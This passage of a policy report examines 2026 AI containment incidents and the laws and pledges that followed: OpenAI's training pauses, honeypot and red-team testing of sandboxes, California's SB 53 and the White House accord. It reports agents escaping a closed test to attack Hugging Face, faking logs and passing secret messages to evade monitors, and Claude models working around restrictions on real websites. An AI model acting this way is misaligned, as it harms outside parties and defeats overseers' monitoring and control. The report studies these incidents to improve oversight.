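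The timing suggested that the government incidents had caused the pause, but four weeks later OpenAI gave a different reason. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Both may have influenced the decision, but they would set different precedents. The government incidents involved agents that were meant to search websites and did more than they were asked. The September incident was a failure to keep a model offline, and it happened within a month of OpenAI's decision that its barriers were strong enough to restart its largest run.

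On either explanation, it took much less to make OpenAI stop in September than in July. In June it had let a test continue after an alarm about agents probing its internal network, but now it halted training of its most capable models over an incident that it said it had contained. Pausing now had a precedent within the company, which told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, about six days after announcing the pause, and disclosed this on 23 October. Before resuming, it barred internet access and had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the exercise also helped other organisations that rely on it.

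| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | First pause, summer 2026 | Second pause, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI stopped | The update | Some training for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Training of its most capable models |
| Stated condition for resuming | None | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| When it resumed | It restored the old version within about a day | 28 August, for the largest run | 1 October |
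| When it disclosed this | The same week | 1 September | 23 October |
| Outside check before resuming | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

By November OpenAI had made some of these lessons part of its general approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* starts with containing models during research, then covers internal use, public release and the disclosure of incidents. By contrast, the review process the company described after GPT-4o began only when it had a release candidate.

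### What "confident" could mean

In September OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. Read literally, this requires only that the safeguards exist. OpenAI presumably meant that they must also work, but it didn't say how well or against what.

Confidence within OpenAI had been a poor guide to whether its barriers would hold, which is a reason to want more detail. The company felt confident enough to resume its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were online again within a day. It also felt confident enough to restart its largest run on 28 August, and another model got online in September. These two failures don't prove that the third judgement was wrong, especially as OpenAI had looked much harder for flaws by then.

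One way to make the condition testable is to set a target for the model's behaviour. In its September post on Astra, OpenAI described tests with "honeypots", or decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the tests can detect the problem. A model that attacked decoys as often as Sol would get through ten independent tests without an attack only about once in 3,700 tries, so even a few tests would show that Astra is different.

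The honeypot results would not show that Astra is safe enough. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of tests. The honeypots used the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face attack, which had 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. If OpenAI had tried Astra once on each of those and seen no attacks, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its attack rate at 3/198, or 1.5%. OpenAI's investigation of the incident covered millions of attempts at tasks by its models, and a rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 attacks per million attempts. Astra might also have recognised the decoys.

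OpenAI could instead set a target for the barriers around the model. Red-teamers who find and fix flaws can't easily tell how many they missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish. They tag the fish from one catch, then use the share of tagged fish in a second catch to estimate how much of the population they caught the first time.

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another, working separately, finds 10, of which 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, and its 10 suggest a total of about 20:

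estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about four undiscovered. A company could promise not to resume training until this estimate fell below one and a final round of attacks found nothing.

The method assumes that the teams search independently. Two groups of agents running on the same model are likely to find and miss the same flaws. If 9 of the flaws were on both lists, the method would estimate a total of about 13, all of them already found, even if several others remained. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own barriers. That is a demanding test, but people or models from outside the company would be more likely to find what its models miss.

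In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a separate pilot study earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have judged in September whether the company had reached the confidence it required, because it had not published a test that the safeguards had to pass. Outsiders also couldn't object to the restart when it happened, because OpenAI disclosed it 22 days later. OpenAI could publish the standard in advance and let an outside reviewer confirm that its defences meet it, since publishing every detail of those defences would help attackers. METR already does something similar when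 it reads unredacted versions of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Anthropic's narrower step

Anthropic, which had reported its own break-ins that summer, reported more incidents on 9 October. During evaluations and internal use, Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

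This was a narrower response than halting training, and it suited how Anthropic's earlier incidents had happened. ABC News noted in August that OpenAI's attack was the only recently disclosed one in which a model had escaped from a closed test. In the other cases, Anthropic and Meta had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake. Anthropic could remove much of the danger by cutting off internet access, while OpenAI also had to build barriers that its models could not break.

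Anthropic's measure is also easier to check. An auditor can test whether an evaluation environment reaches the internet, but has no comparable way to test whether the confidence of a company's leaders is justified.

A configuration error could still put a model online despite a ban on internet access. Such errors did so in both Anthropic's earlier break-ins and OpenAI's September incident, so both companies need to check the connection before each run. The suspension also applies to evaluations, whereas some of the October incidents arose in internal use. Finally, testing a model offline reveals less about how it will behave on real websites, where customers will want to use it.

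Detection can also take a long time. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". OpenAI did not disclose the summer's government incidents until September. When an incident affects people outside the company, a pause that begins at detection may come long after they needed the warning.

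### Voluntary pauses and compulsory ones

The main argument for voluntary pauses is that they are fast. A company is often the first to know that its model has misbehaved, and it can stop a training run the same day without waiting for a law or an international agreement. On the day OpenAI disclosed its first pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". The company said its new security requirements had brought great cost and delays.

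A pause can also set a precedent for other companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra slowdown may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities. The next company with a similar result will find it harder to argue that developers don't slow down for this reason.

Critics can answer that a company which pauses voluntarily also decides when the pause ends. It loses money and some of its lead each day it stops training, so it has an incentive to decide quickly that the problem is fixed. OpenAI's pauses were too short to put its position in the industry at much risk, so they don't settle Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. OpenAI has shown that it will stop for a week or two, but not what it would do if the repairs took a year.

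Outsiders also depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more details, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date and published it a month later. The report was long and specific, and disclosed the unflattering decision of 27 June, but no rule guarantees that the next one will be as candid.

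The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown across the industry, which suggests that neither thinks pauses by single companies are enough. But President Trump believes that fears about AI are overblown, and said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China.

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. They cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. Under the bill, companies would no longer make these decisions alone, although the secretary would need to know about an incident before acting on it.

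The bill's reporting rules might not provide that information. They cover a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model hiding its actions from monitoring. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a company would have to report these only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Its drafters seem to have assumed, like those of the EU's research exemption, that tests would not affect anything outside them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have required it to report the incident the bill's sponsors cited.

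## Laws meant to produce evidence: California's SB 53 and the White House accord

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's pauses only when the company chose to tell them. California has tried to make the public less dependent on voluntary disclosure. Its law SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. The White House accord of September 2026 is milder, a pledge by six companies to check themselves. Neither limits how dangerous a model may be, but lawmakers hoped that SB 53 would give them the evidence to set a limit later.

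### From a veto to "trust but verify"

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress from California told Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Newsom then turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. The group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) bases its principles on "trust but verify", meaning that the state relies on companies' expertise but makes them disclose enough for others to check their claims. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, drew on the report when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency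 Measure*.

The report's historical cases include tobacco and fossil fuels. By the late 1950s, tobacco companies' own researchers largely accepted that smoking caused cancer, but the companies told the public for decades that the question was open. Much of the proof came out in the 1990s, when lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s, while the company stressed the uncertainty in public. Requiring companies to disclose such findings early could have given governments decades more to act.

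The analogy works if AI companies also know about dangers that the public doesn't. Sometimes they do, as when OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But often the companies don't know either. Nobody at OpenAI could have looked up how often its new model would attack an outside organisation. A disclosure law can reveal evidence that a company already has, but to get evidence that nobody has gathered, it must also require companies to run tests and record what goes wrong.

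The report proposed a public register of AI incidents similar to those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. SB 53 requires companies to report incidents but keeps the individual reports confidential.

### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to developers whose models exceed its compute threshold, and most of its duties apply only to those with large revenues. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes that few companies may currently meet both tests.

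| Duty | Who has it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Review it yearly, and publish changes within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report | All covered developers, with more detail from large ones | With each new frontier model | The public |
| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's emergency office, Cal OES |
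| Report critical safety incidents | All covered developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in an emergency |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The law doesn't specify how companies should assess or reduce such risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers have to describe only "whether and how" they do so. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not mislead the public about its risks or its compliance.

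These rules turn a voluntary safety framework into a legal commitment. When OpenAI's framework called for slowing down work on Astra in August 2026, ignoring it could have broken California law as well as embarrassed the company. The drawback is that companies can reduce their legal risk by promising less, and vague promises are hard to enforce.

The first public dispute under the law was about the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that these safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.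 If a company can decide what its framework meant after releasing a model, the framework constrains the company only weakly.

SB 53 also forbids companies to punish or silence staff who report a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer on another team who discovered such a danger by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

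Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. The maximum penalty under the EU's AI Act is at least 15 times as high as California's.

### The first year

No official figures on incidents exist yet. Cal OES must send the governor and the legislature a yearly summary, but the first isn't due until January 2027. Its web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, has instructions for filing a report but no count of the reports received. The summary will combine and anonymise the incidents, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

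A low number of reported incidents could mean that little went wrong, that the definition of an incident is too narrow, or that companies aren't reporting. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem. The law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

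The fullest assessment of the law so far, *Trust but Verify*, is more favourable. In this report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 "a critical first step" and note that it has inspired similar laws in two other states. They also say California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Several contributors are close to the subject, including Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report and now works at Anthropic, and another who has joined Cal OES.

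OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The state had already said that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack by its own agents.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The July 2026 attack clearly falls outside three of them:

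| Kind of incident | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this leads to death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the damage was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Disputed |

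The fourth kind requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these conditions to the attack within weeks and concluded that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report it. They thought the second condition was probably met, because the test was designed to elicit hacking within a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since the agents might have been using every available means to solve the task. They found the third condition the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and injured nobody.

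Evidence published later strengthens the case for reporting. In late August METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which is a clear way to deceive whoever monitors them. The third condition is still open to argument, but agents that can escape a closed test, break into a company and disguise their activity have many of the abilities needed for a far more destructive attack. On the facts now public, the law seems better read as covering the incident.

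California's officials took the other view. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so his conclusion may have been reasonable given what he knew. But a company faces the same difficulty, because it has 15 days to decide whether an incident meets conditions that investigators may need a month to establish. It also has an interest in deciding that the incident doesn't meet them. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a reporting law should produce this information, so it makes little sense to require it before anyone has to report.

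The definition has another, probably unintended, gap. If a thief copied the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until somebody was hurt.

### Why near misses matter

Near misses matter because serious accidents are rare. Suppose AI developers have 60 near misses a year, and for every 300 near misses, one accident injures somebody. A law that covers only injuries would produce one report every five years on average, with an 82% chance of none in the first year. If the law covered near misses, it would produce about 60 reports a year, enough to reveal patterns before anyone is hurt.

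NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has run a confidential system for reporting near misses in American aviation since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends trying similar protection for AI developers that report early and candidly, and extending reporting to near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

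*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws don't say what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the company must keep. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided both. It limited METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of agent activity, although it had detected odd behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. They learned a great deal about the agents but much less about why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

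More reporting would have drawbacks too. Officials could miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones, and a company that expects bad publicity may not look as hard for problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest brief initial notices, longer deadlines for less urgent events and minimum standards for risk assessments. Without such standards, a company could avoid reporting a danger by not looking for it.

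### New York and Illinois

New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an oversight office. It lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to the privacy association IAPP.

Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits by an independent third party. No other American jurisdiction requires such audits of AI developers' safety practices, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The audits could address ARI's objection to California's law, because someone would check whether a company follows its own framework. But if the company writes the standard the auditor checks against, a weak framework can still pass.

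California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, so companies don't have to prepare three different kinds of report. But an incident that falls outside the definition isn't covered in any of the three states. New York and Illinois treated California's definition as a precedent before anyone knew how well it would work.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Some reports call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the text asks of companies with frontier models:

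1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, and ensure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that problems are fixed.

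The accord carries no penalty. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the move towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

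At the time of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI already had monitoring, internal safety reviewers and a board committee that oversaw them, but its staff still let the test continue after an alarm. An outside auditor who asked how staff respond to alarms might have found this weakness. The accord could therefore help if the audits are demanding, but the companies will work out the standards among themselves.

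The accord also provides little evidence to anyone outside the company. Its four layers send findings to the company's board, and none calls for a report to the government or the public. Informing directors does not ensure that the public learns of a risk, as the tobacco companies showed.

In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them. A new White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose such incidents, and assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for this. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the government's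 response may matter more than the applications.

The federal process could become binding indirectly, through California law. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, Cal OES may recognise federal guidance on incident reporting that is at least roughly as strict as its own rules. A developer that chose to follow that guidance instead would violate California law if it then failed to comply with it.

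### How much evidence a rule should need

The argument over SB 1047 was part of a wider one about "evidence-based AI policy". In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that experts disagree about AI's risks partly because the evidence is thin, and that governments should invest in better evidence. They wanted researchers to measure how much risk AI adds beyond existing tools, developers to be more transparent, and someone to monitor harms after release. Bommasani later helped write the California report.

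Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is valuable but think a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They cite tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which kept asking for more research to delay regulation. AI companies are in a good position to do the same because they control access to their models. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that uncover evidence, such as independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

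The two groups therefore want many of the same laws. They disagree more about who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is missing. SB 53 puts few restrictions on a model in the meantime, so in practice the burden stays with the state.

Some critics think even disclosure goes too far. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and burden companies. SB 53 partly addresses the risk of exposure by letting companies redact such material if they explain why and keep the original for five years. The objection about burden is weak because the law's main duties fall only on large companies, but it would become stronger if California lowered the revenue threshold.

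Other supporters of free markets accept mandatory disclosure because it doesn't lock in technical rules too early. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Wiener thinks the events of 2026 have settled the argument about SB 1047. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told Mission Local. He is right that AI agents have now escaped their developers' control. But the mass deaths and crippled infrastructure that the bill was mainly meant to prevent have not happened, so the critics were not wrong about everything. Wiener also believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own initiative, but only if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm,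 and lawyers could have argued about that wording too. The bill's audits might have made more difference than its reporting rules.

### Whether disclosure escapes the evidence dilemma

Disclosure rules ease the dilemma between acting too early and too late because a mistaken one does little damage. If AI turns out to be safer than feared, California will have made a few rich companies write unnecessary reports. Whether the state can safely wait for those reports before doing more depends on how quickly they would reveal a danger.

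Suppose there is a 10% chance that a type of model has a dangerous flaw. A strict rule would prevent all the harm but would impose a burden of 20 units, whether or not the flaw exists. Without the rule, the flaw would do 100 units of harm a year. Disclosure imposes a burden of 1 unit a year, and the state adopts the strict rule only if disclosure reveals the flaw. The expected losses are:

| Policy | Expected loss |
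|---|---|
| Adopt the strict rule now | 20 |
| Rely on disclosure, which would reveal the flaw after one year | 1 + 0.1 × (100 + 20) = 13 |
| Rely on disclosure, which would reveal the flaw after two years | 2 + 0.1 × (200 + 20) = 24 |

With these numbers, disclosure is the best policy if it works within a year and the worst if it takes two. That time includes how long lawmakers take to respond. If the first failure could be catastrophic, the harm in the first year may be too great to justify waiting, however good the reports are.

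By this standard, SB 53's reporting rules have not yet done much to shorten the wait for evidence. GovAI notes that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies' voluntary disclosures, companies that had been breached, and government testers. Most of the evidence that changed lawmakers' minds in 2026 would probably have come out without the law. Outsiders can't tell whether the confidential summaries of internal risks have been more useful.

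The law also doesn't specify what the state should do if the reports are alarming. Without an agreed response, each new piece of evidence can restart the argument over whether it is strong enough to act on. The legislature could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which findings will trigger stricter duties. For example, an escape from a closed test could trigger an outside investigation, and a second escape could require an independent check before the company resumes similar tests. Such a rule would give companies a reason to hide escapes, so it would need good whistleblower protection and heavier penalties for concealing an escape than for the escape itself.

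California is considering much stronger measures. On 18 November Newsom's administration recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training and before release, widen incident reporting and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Newsom had also signed two bills to prepare for more outside checking, one on organisations that verify AI systems and the other creating a register of AI auditors.

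The state now has a short track record for escapes during testing and can design rules around known failures. The administration also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state has much less evidence to guide that cap. Developers could report how much of their research AI already does, which would help the state anticipate the danger. But nobody has observed a model taking over the whole process, so lawmakers will have to decide on the cap without a track record.
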